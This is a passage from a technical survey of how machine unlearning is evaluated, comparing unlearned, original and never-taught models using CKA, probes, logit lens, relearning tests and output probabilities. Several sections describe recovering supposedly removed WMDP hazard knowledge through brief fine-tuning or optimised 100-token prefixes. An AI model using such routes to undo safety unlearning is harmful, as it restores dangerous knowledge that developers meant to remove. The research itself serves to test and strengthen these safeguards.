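When the original model is the reference, $\Phi$ is 1 minus the CKA on the forgotten class, so it is higher when the unlearned model's representations are less similar to the original's. With the never-taught model as the reference, $\Phi$ is the CKA itself, so greater similarity raises the score. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

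| Model | Score with the original as reference | Score with the never-taught model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Never-taught | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Further training on retained classes only | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |

When the original model was the reference, POUR-D scored slightly better than the never-taught model, which it is supposed to imitate. When the never-taught model was the reference, POUR-D scored only a little better than the original model, and gradient ascent scored worse than the original.

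The separate CKA values explain the gap. On the forgotten class, the never-taught model had a CKA of 0.26 with the original, and POUR-D had 0.23. But the CKA between POUR-D and the never-taught model was only 0.31, so POUR-D changed the representation by about the right amount but produced a different one from the never-taught model's. Le and colleagues say the two scores show a similar trend, and POUR-D does come first on both among the methods that use only the forget set. But further training on the retained classes does worse than POUR-D on one score and much better on the other.

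The right amount of change also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the original and never-taught models had a CKA of 0.60 on the forgotten class. The original scored 0.68 with the never-taught model as the reference, higher than POUR-D's 0.65.

### How much never-taught models differ from one another

Two never-taught models won't have identical representations either. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without one CIFAR-10 class, each with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. On images of the missing class, the reference interval for CKA between pairs of these models ran from 0.78 to 0.84. An unlearned model with a CKA of 0.8 to a never-taught model on these images is therefore as similar to it as another never-taught model would be.

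None of the seven methods they tested came that close. The two versions of POUR scored 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the original model. SSD and SCRUB, which Jang and colleagues also tested, scored 0.60 and 0.52, and a method called Amnesiac scored 0.09. A new never-taught model, held out as a check, scored 0.80. A score below the interval shows a mismatch, but CKA can miss small differences, so a score inside the interval doesn't prove that the model has forgotten everything.

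Yong and colleagues also compared the directions in which average representations had moved from the original model's. On the forgotten class, the methods moved in much the same direction as retraining, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.93. On the retained classes, SSD and SCRUB had negative similarities (−0.34 and −0.28), while the held-out never-taught model had 0.54. These figures are harder to interpret than CKA because they compare raw coordinates, and separately trained networks may use different ones. Part of the agreement on the forgotten class may come from moving away from the same starting average.

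Their relearning test includes never-taught models, the baseline that Xu and colleagues lacked. They trained each model on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes through those images it needed to recognise 90% of new ones. Seven of the ten never-taught models reached this level, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD models needed 25 to 35, and two of three POUR-D models needed 15 or 16. The faster learning suggests that these unlearned models had kept something useful about the class. CKA similarity to the never-taught models did not predict relearning speed. POUR-D was slightly more similar to them than SSD was, yet it relearned faster, and Amnesiac, one of the least similar, never reached 90%.

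*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal representations of a retrained model. It found that early layers stayed very similar across original, unlearned and retrained models, while later layers differed more. The conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to match behaviour, since different hidden states can produce the same answers. Tests that compare an unlearned model with a never-taught model on individual facts, like those of Lee and colleagues, are narrower and more directly about the knowledge the model contains.

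Random seeds affect language models too. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tested unlearning 1% of TOFU on five versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that differed only in their training seeds. After gradient ascent, their scores covered nearly the full possible range. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that results also depend on a model's training path, and that differences between seeds grow as unlearning continues. A comparison between one unlearned model and one never-taught model may therefore reflect the two particular runs as much as the unlearning method.

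### Updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole

The choice of optimiser can bring a model's behaviour closer to that of a never-taught model even when the loss stays the same. Standard optimisers such as AdamW scale the update to each weight separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, instead treat each matrix as a whole. They factor its gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions and $\Sigma$ holds a strength for each pair of directions. They then discard the strengths and change the weights by

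$$\Delta W = -\eta\, UV^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first pair of directions as along the second. The spectral update moves them equally far along both. Choi and colleagues prove that this is the steepest way to lower the loss if the size of an update means the most it can change a layer's output for an input of standard size. Calculating the exact update would take too long in a large model, so they use faster approximations. The most accurate is an optimiser called SOAP.

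They tested the approach on TOFU and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after forgetting 5% of the authors in the dataset. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
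| GradDiff, SOAP | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| NPO, AdamW | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| NPO, SOAP | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| RMU, AdamW | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RMU, SOAP | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The last model matches the never-taught one only in overall score, although Choi and colleagues call the two indistinguishable on their metrics. Its memorisation score is higher than the never-taught model's, so it reproduces less of the forgotten material than a model that never saw it, and its privacy score is lower. Switching to SOAP still brought all three component scores closer to the never-taught model's for both RMU and NPO. But when the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO scored 0.69 overall with either optimiser.

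These results concern behaviour. Choi and colleagues compared hidden states only with the original model's. RMU with SOAP moved forget-set states further from the original than RMU with AdamW did, and moved retain-set states about the same distance as AdamW. As the POUR-D results showed, a representation can move further from the original model's without getting closer to the never-taught model's.

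Their relearning test is more informative because it includes a never-taught model. They trained each model on a tenth of the forget set, then measured how much of an answer's opening it needed to reproduce the rest. With every loss function, the spectral version ended up reproducing less than the AdamW version, and NPO with SOAP stayed close to the never-taught model throughout.

### Recognising an unlearned model from its outputs

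Unlearning can also leave traces unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether a response came from an original model or an unlearned one. The classifiers used either the response text or the model's activations just before the output scores. They could detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and detection was easier in larger models.

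Chen and colleagues examined models unlearned with RMU and NPO, using WMDP as the forget set and MMLU questions as unrelated prompts. They found the activations on unrelated prompts especially revealing. They projected Yi-34B's activations onto the directions of greatest variation and found that unlearning had shifted the activations. The shift didn't always appear in the final layer, but after RMU it was visible in the output of an MLP at layer 13.

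A never-taught model would also differ slightly from the original, if only because of its random seed, so being distinguishable from the original doesn't prove that unlearning has failed. The study would need never-taught models to show how much of the difference is unavoidable, and WMDP doesn't include any. But a classifier trained to detect RMU in one model also worked well on others. Chance differences between training runs would not explain that, so RMU seems to leave a characteristic mark.

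This matters most when the deletion is meant to be private. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that someone may be able to infer which data a model has unlearned even if nobody can retrieve the forgotten knowledge.

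## Testing the diagnostics on models whose internal state is known

Probes and relearning tests can both mislead. Researchers can find out which diagnostics to trust by trying them on models whose contents they already know.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on data that included a tenth of the TOFU authors and 30 on data that left them out. They then checked how well 12 metrics told the two groups apart, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second. AUROC is 0.5 for a metric no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Lee and colleagues later ran the test on 20 metrics, including some that measure models' internals. Their activation-patching score reached 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927, but CKA reached only 0.648.

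TOFU's comparison of true and false answers, which uses only the model's output, reached 0.947. The test was easy for output-based metrics because a model that has learned the facts and never unlearned them favours the right answers. Neither group included a model that retained the facts but did not reveal them in its output.

A newer measure of suppressed knowledge has a similar gap. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's hidden states for a question that names its subject with those for an anonymous version of it. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but varied widely in direction for TOFU's invented authors. However, Harry Potter differs from the invented authors in other ways besides being known to the models, and the researchers had no never-taught model for comparison.

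Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, supplied the missing case by building models that still hold the facts but rarely give them as answers.

### Building a model that must still know

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12 that includes Paris, Cairo and Oslo. Each city is a single token, so questions, probes and the logit lens all test for the same word. The forget set covers 48 of the people and the retain set 60. The other 48 are controls, whose cities no model learned. Guessing at random from the list would be right 8.3% of the time.

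The original models are GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million. Kaleem fine-tuned both until they named the right city for nearly all of the forget and retain sets. The never-taught models, three for each base model, started from the same weights and were trained for the same number of passes, but only on the retain set. They named the right city for 2 to 6% of the forget set.

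For the suppressed models, Kaleem used NPO with a retain term but let it change only the top layers: the last one or the last three of 12 in GPT-2, and the last one or the last seven of 28 in Qwen3. Below the changed layers, the hidden states are identical to the original model's for every prompt, so unlearning can't have removed anything they contain. This method works only if the original model already has the city in its lower layers. A probe at block 9 of GPT-2 found it there, with an AUROC of 0.91 for the model in which only the last layer was changed.

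### Comparing models at the same amount of forgetting

A method can usually make a model forget more by doing more damage, so Kaleem set limits on both. A model qualified if it answered at most 15% of forget-set questions correctly and kept at least 80% of the original's accuracy on the retain set. Its perplexity on ordinary sentences, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, also had to be at most 1.2 times the original's. Kaleem checked each run every 20 or 40 steps and kept the earliest version that qualified.

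The frozen-layer models qualified easily. Hiding the facts in the last few layers raised perplexity less than training the whole network to forget them.

The real methods were less successful. GradDiff failed on both GPT-2 and Qwen3. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified, but RMU never brought forget-set accuracy below 99% without exceeding the perplexity limit. On Qwen3, NPO qualified after Kaleem raised that limit to 1.35 times the original perplexity, although one of its three runs also met the old limit. Only one RMU run qualified on Qwen3, and only barely, with 14.9% accuracy and 1.195 times the original perplexity, after Kaleem had allowed more training. Kaleem made both changes after seeing the first results, so the comparison between methods is less rigorous than the comparison between the models with known contents.

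Kaleem also describes a bug that looked like forgetting. An earlier version of the code padded short prompts to the length of longer ones, which made GPT-2 process them at the wrong positions. As a result, the original model scored 38% accuracy on the forget set instead of 100%.

### Telling suppression from absence

In this experiment, the AUROC compares people instead of models. Let $s_i$ be a diagnostic's score for forget-set person $i$ in the model under test, and $t_j$ its score for person $j$ in a never-taught model. With 48 people on each side,

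$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{48^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value below 0.5 means that the tested model tends to score lower than the never-taught one. For two unrelated sets of 48 scores, chance alone would give values between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases. The other never-taught models mostly stayed between 0.44 and 0.56.

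Answers to questions did not distinguish the frozen-layer models from a never-taught one. For questions worded as in training, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55, largely because the 15% limit excluded any model that still answered many of them. The AUROC for reworded questions, 0.51 to 0.58, is more informative because those questions were not used to select the models.

The internal diagnostics did separate the models. Kaleem trained linear probes to predict each person's city of birth from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and tested them only on people who were not in their training data. A probe could therefore learn how the model represents "Paris", but could not have memorised the birthplace of anyone it was tested on. This avoids the problem with probes trained on other questions about the same TOFU author.

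The relearning test has a similar safeguard. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forget-set people, measured the gain in accuracy on the other half, and compared it with the gain from fine-tuning on people no model had been taught about. Knowing where one invented person was born doesn't help a model work out where another was born, so a larger gain on the forget set is evidence that the model had kept some of what it was taught.

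| Diagnostic | Frozen layers, GPT-2 | Frozen layers, Qwen3 | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81, 0.89 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.52–0.61 (all layers probed) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in middle layers | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.51, 0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
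| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

Probes, the logit lens and relearning gave values between 0.65 and 1.00 for the frozen-layer models. The logit lens also let Kaleem see where the answer disappeared, because its readings matched the original model's exactly up to the last frozen layer and fell only in the layers above it.

This validates the diagnostics for one kind of hiding, in which the lower layers keep the fact in its original form, where a probe can easily find it. A method that changes the whole network could leave the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read, and the frozen-layer models don't cover that case. The facts are also unusually simple, and the models are tiny by current standards. A fact that takes several words to state, or one that appeared in thousands of training documents, may leave different traces.

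### Where probes and relearning disagree

To compare diagnostics that use different units, Kaleem placed each model on a scale between the two reference models. If $\bar d(M)$ is a diagnostic's average score for model $M$, the position is

$$\mathrm{pos}(M) = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(\text{never-taught})}{\bar d(\text{original}) - \bar d(\text{never-taught})}$$

If a probe is right for 10% of people in the never-taught model, 90% in the original and 18% in an unlearned one, the unlearned model's position is 0.1.

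With a probe at block 21 of Qwen3, NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 on this scale and RMU scored 0.00, while the frozen-layer models scored 0.78 to 1.00. Probes predicted the right city for 11 to 17% of forget-set people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the never-taught model. By this test alone, both methods had removed the facts.

Relearning gave the opposite result. NPO's position was 0.70 to 0.84, RMU's was 3.2, and the frozen-layer models' positions were between 1.3 and 3.2. Positions can exceed 1 because the original model is a poor upper reference for this test: it already answers nearly every question correctly, so it has almost no accuracy to gain. Kaleem notes that the scale becomes unstable when the two reference models barely differ.

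The relearning test and the probes conflict more clearly for RMU than for NPO. RMU's AUROC was 0.82 for relearning and about 0.5 for the probes. For NPO on Qwen3, relearning gave 0.58 to 0.61, which is almost the same as the last-layer probe and within the range that chance could produce. The two NPO runs on GPT-2, at 0.69 and 0.61, are slightly stronger evidence. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model for each architecture, so it is unknown how much the results vary between training seeds.

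The way Kaleem ran RMU may explain much of its conflict. Training changed only the MLPs in blocks 18 to 20 of Qwen3, so the hidden states below block 18 stayed identical to the original model's, as in the frozen-layer models. The forget term applied only at the answer and at the last token of the prompt, so RMU scrambled the hidden state at the same position from which the probes read the city. The logit lens still showed a partial trace in the middle layers.

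The NPO case is harder to explain because NPO could change every layer. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to a solution that encodes the facts, even after a linear probe can no longer detect them in the hidden states. This is plausible because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, but the experiment did not test it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give stronger evidence that a model can behave like a never-taught one without resembling it inside. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a never-taught model on the English only. They then fine-tuned the first model to copy the second one's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster. A second copy, trained from random weights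 to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the never-taught model. Both copies had the same target, so the difference must come from what the first one's weights held beforehand. The same thing happened when multiplication and division took the place of Korean.

### Less likely than in a model that never knew

The last row of the table compares the models' outputs. All the unlearned models gave the right city a much lower probability than a never-taught model did. *MUSE* (2024) had already called this failure over-unlearning and treated it as a privacy problem, because an abnormally large loss on forgotten text can reveal that the text was once in the training data. Lee and colleagues' activation-patching score can't detect it, because the score is capped at 1 however far a model moves beyond the never-taught one.

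Kaleem measured log-probabilities in nats, where a fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. In the never-taught models, the right city averaged −9.0 nats for GPT-2 and −11.4 for Qwen3. Guessing evenly among the 12 cities would give −2.5, so these models already gave a wrong city high probability for many people, probably because fine-tuning had trained them to strongly favor one city. In Qwen3's frozen-layer models, the average was about −70 nats, a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹.

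NPO's loss helps explain the size of the fall, because it has no target for the answer's probability. Zhang and colleagues slow the training with the factor $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which shrinks only gradually at Kaleem's setting of $\beta = 0.1$. The original Qwen3 model gives the right city a probability close to 1. When training has lowered the city's log-probability to the never-taught level of −11.4 nats, $r^\beta$ is $e^{-1.14}$, or 0.32, and the factor is still about half its initial value. At −49 nats, where one of the NPO runs ended, the factor is about 0.015.

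Part of the fall is general damage, unrelated to the forgotten facts. No model was ever taught the control people's cities, so any fall in the probability of those cities after unlearning is a measure of this damage. The table gives the average fall relative to the never-taught model, in nats.

| Model | Fall for control people | Further fall for forget-set people | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
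| GPT-2, frozen layers | 10.0 and 14.1 | 8.6 and 22.7 | 18.6 and 36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9 and 16.8 | 7.8 and 9.7 | 23.7 and 26.5 |
| Qwen3, frozen layers | 13.4 to 21.4 | 38.8 to 44.3 | 57.7 to 60.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0 to 14.6 | 13.2 to 31.5 | 23.2 to 46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

About two-thirds of NPO's effect in GPT-2 was general damage, compared with 30 to 43% in Qwen3. RMU barely lowered the scores for the control people's cities. The additional drop for forget-set people was statistically significant in every model.

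That further fall may not be specific to the right city, because unlearning could have made all 12 cities less likely whenever a prompt named someone from the forget set. The models in this comparison still ranked the right city first for up to 15% of the forget set, so it had not dropped below the others for everyone. Comparing the right city's probability with those of the other 11 cities for the same person would show whether the model still connects that person with that city, even if the connection only lowers the city's probability.

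Kaleem cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) as finding the same gap, about 2.8 nats, but its figure describes the opposite error. Yang and Yeung taught made-up facts to nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using five seeds for each, and trained a matched never-taught model for each of the 45 cases. Some unlearned models seemed adequate because their outputs were close to the never-taught model's on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than the level for facts they had never learned. This means they gave the forgotten facts about 17 times the probability expected for unlearned facts, so they had kept some of the knowledge.

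Another of their results does agree with Kaleem's. When methods were compared at matched forgetting, GA and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the never-taught model's. Their outputs were about twice as far from that model's as those of methods that try to restore earlier behaviour, such as task-vector subtraction. Yet 77 to 87% of the candidates from GA, NPO and one other loss-based method still showed leftover knowledge when tested with new wordings. The same training loss can therefore suppress a fact too much in one setting and too little in another, and a test with a single wording could miss either error.

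A model can suppress facts without over-suppressing them. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the raw score of each forgotten answer. In 12 of the 45 cases, the model passed all their output tests because the penalty happened to bring the answer close to its never-taught probability. The Korean-trained model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* would presumably pass too, since it had learned to copy a never-taught model's probabilities. Checking for over-suppression flagged all of Kaleem's unlearned models, but a model that passes this check may still know the facts.

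Kaleem calls this the easiest test in the study to run, since it needs only output probabilities. But it also needs a matched never-taught model, which takes a lot of compute to train if the knowledge was learned in pretraining. *FaLW* (2026) avoids this for classifiers by estimating the right level from unseen examples of the same class. Invented control people could serve the same purpose for a language model. They would work less well for facts that can be inferred from the retain set, because a never-taught model predicts those better than unrelated facts. Yang and Yeung found this on TOFU, where the never-taught model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget set, compared with about 8 on new questions of a similar kind.

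### Why the distance moved is a poor test

In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, Kaleem had judged unlearning by how far it moved the hidden states. If $d_F$ is the average distance that they move for forget-set people, relative to their original size, and $d_C$ is the same for control people, a change counted as specific to the forget set when

$$\frac{d_F}{d_C} \ge 1.5$$

Like CKA and PCA distance, this measures how much the representation changed, not what it still contains. Kaleem tested the rule on a case of known removal, created with a method called LEACE.

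*LEACE* (2023) erases a concept, such as a person's birth city, from hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect it. The proof rests on averages. A linear classifier's average loss on the hidden states for Paris can't be lower than its loss on their average, provided the loss is convex, as the usual ones are. If the states for all 12 cities have the same average, the classifier can do no better than it would by ignoring its input. The converse also holds, so making the averages equal is both enough and necessary. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change:

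$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states, and $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions in which they vary with the city, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With 12 cities there are at most 11 such directions, out of the 768 in GPT-2 Small's hidden state.

The guarantee covers only a classifier's average loss, so some information can remain. A nonlinear classifier may still identify the city. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank examples better than chance. Suppose nine of ten Paris prompts score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while every London prompt scores 0. Both cities' scores average zero, yet a Paris prompt outranks a London prompt 90% of the time.

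After Kaleem applied LEACE to the original models' hidden states, the probes predicted the right city 0% of the time at every layer, below the 8.3% expected from guessing. This is probably because LEACE made the average hidden state the same for every city across all 48 people, including those held out for testing. If the Paris-born people used to train a probe lie slightly to one side of that average, the held-out ones must lie on the other side, so the probe misclassifies them.

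LEACE still failed the 1.5 rule at every layer of GPT-2, with ratios of 1.08 to 1.40, and at blocks 14 and 19 of Qwen3. Kaleem counts these failures as errors in the rule, because LEACE did remove the information. But the rule is arguably right here, because LEACE erases the city from the hidden states for everyone, including the control people, so its effect isn't specific to the forget set.

The never-taught models are a better counterexample. In GPT-2, their ratios were only 1.02 to 1.26, about the same as NPO's 1.04 to 1.33. In Qwen3, the rule rejected every NPO run, although probes put those models near the never-taught level. It accepted RMU, with ratios of 2.9 to 3.4, and the model in which only the last layer could change. That layer's output had moved 1.60 times as far for forget-set people as for control people, while the 27 layers below it still held every city.

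## Why some methods are undone more easily than others

A little further training can bring back much of what a model seemed to have forgotten, but how much varies by method. After the training on school maths described earlier, the RMU model regained about 92% of its lost biology accuracy, while the NPO model regained about half. Researchers need a measurement that counts only recovered knowledge before they look for the cause of such differences inside the models.

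### Relearning as a measurement

One way to test an unlearning method is to train the unlearned model on the forget set and count the steps until the facts return. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that this count has no baseline. The model may be learning some of the facts anew from the forget set. A method could also pass the test by slowing all fine-tuning, without removing anything.

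They defined removal through a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from chance. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer:

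$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by splitting the forget set into two parts, $T$ and $V$, chosen so that knowing the facts in one doesn't help anyone guess the facts in the other. They unlearned both parts, trained the model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. As in Kaleem's later relearning test, any gain on $V$ must come from information still in the weights. This happens because unlearning usually hides many facts in the same way, and training on some of them can undo the hiding for all.

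Their recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from the guessing score to the original score.

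The results were different when Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach the model the birthdays of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Tests on invented facts, including TOFU, may therefore make some methods look more robust than they are on pretrained knowledge.

The researchers also used the birthdays to check the test itself in two ways. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, so the training taught it little or nothing about the held-out people. The second check used a model that still had to contain the facts after unlearning. The researchers taught the birthdays to the first half of its layers, then allowed only the second half to change during unlearning, much as Kaleem later did with frozen layers. Unlearning lowered the model's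 accuracy from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ raised it to 83%.

A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that a method suppressed the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove that it removed them. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some would not recover the rest.

### Tests that teach the answers

Many other relearning tests lack these safeguards. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests often put new information into the model and then count it as recovered. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved substantially, although it had no forgotten knowledge to recover.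 It may have learned the question format or patterns in how GPT-4 invents authors. An unlearned model would show the same gain, which an evaluator could mistake for relearning.

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to adversarial prompts. Other researchers had earlier used an automatically optimised prefix of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take up roughly 1,430 bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers.

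This calculation gives only an upper limit. The search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, which could not supply the answers to the other thousand or more. Those answers more plausibly came from the original model, because the search also compared the unlearned model's hidden states with the original's. To show that a prefix can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a model that had memorised the test, and it raised a different model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have done this partly by making that model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

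Their results on answer formats are more damaging. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. After relearning, NPO models similarly regained their accuracy in choosing letters, but not in assigning the highest probability to the text of the right answer. A test that uses only letters can therefore show a recovery that a user asking open questions would not see.

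Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and that they test several answer formats. Several designs already meet the first recommendation. The split into $T$ and $V$ does so if the facts are independent and a never-taught model gains nothing from the same training. Training on unrelated data does so too, because it adds no forgotten facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored performance after RMU and LLMU, an early method based on gradient ascent. The later maths experiment had a similar result for RMU, but performance recovered less after the other methods tested.

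Another safeguard is to give a never-taught model the same training as the unlearned ones, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used TOFU to measure extraction strength. This is 1 minus the share of an answer that a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word, so a model that needs the first three words of ten scores 0.7. After one pass over the retain set, the never-taught version of Llama-3.2-1B went from 0.064 to 0.063. The gain that Feng and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions did not appear when models had to write the answers. After ten passes over the retain and forget sets together, the never-taught model reached 0.365 and the RMU model 0.999, so much of the gain from a long relearning run can be new learning.

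None of these designs shows how much the question format affects the results. Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain text but trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, so some of their 88% may be a recovered ability to pick answer letters.

### Distance from the original weights

One explanation for why forgetting is easily undone is that the unlearned model's weights are still very close to the original's, so a small change can restore them. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough that they could also train models without the images to be forgotten. They made a network with about 11 million weights forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model trained without them recognises ordinary aeroplanes anyway.

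After unlearning with several methods, including SCRUB and random labels, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 50%, close to the never-taught model's. Further training on the retain set, which contains none of those pictures, raised it to nearly 100%, while the never-taught model stayed at about 50%. The unlearned models must therefore have kept some information about the forgotten pictures.

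Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights, using the norm of the change across the whole network. The weights had generally moved least in the models that relearned most. To test whether distance could serve as a defence, the researchers designed methods that increase it. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Relearning then raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures only from 46% to 59%. The most resistant methods also gave the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

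The experiment doesn't isolate distance as the cause. Noise large enough to move the model far away may also destroy the fine detail that the network needs to recall unusual pictures, which would make the forgetting last regardless of distance. Distance also doesn't always help in practice. A method that rewards distance no longer resisted being undone when the researchers used it with the same settings on a network twice the size.

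They also tried a second predictor, linear mode connectivity. To test it, they mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and checked whether accuracy collapsed at some mixture. Such a collapse, called a barrier, suggests that the two models are separate solutions, with no easy path from one to the other. Distance was the more reliable predictor, since a method that created a barrier but moved the weights little was less resistant to being undone. Barriers may be no use as a predictor in language models, since Chen and colleagues found none for GradDiff, NPO or RMU on TOFU and so could not use them to rank those methods.

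Rounding the weights of small classifiers did not bring back the forgotten pictures, although it restored forgotten text in some language models.

### Where the changes fall

Distance alone is a weak predictor of robustness to relearning, as a test with random noise shows. Chen and colleagues added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until the model had moved 404 units, as far as some strong unlearning methods move it. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model had forgotten almost nothing that relearning could restore, yet anyone judging by distance alone would have called it robust.

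Their alternative, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), asks whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. For a weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies input $j$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget-set and retain-set text. Two scores describe the weight's relative importance:

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

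The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $D$ as the table of squared weight changes, FRAG is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

For example, two weights might each have size 1. The first has an input of size 2 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. Then $\mathcal{F}$ is (2, 0.5) and $\mathcal{R}$ is (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives $0.97 - 0.24 = 0.73$, while changing both equally gives 0, however large the change.

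FRAG should work because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the input $x_j$ as a factor. If that input is close to zero on all the text used for relearning, the weight hardly changes, so the effect of unlearning on it remains. This argument is strongest when relearning uses only the retain set, because forget-set text makes the input active again and weakens the protection.

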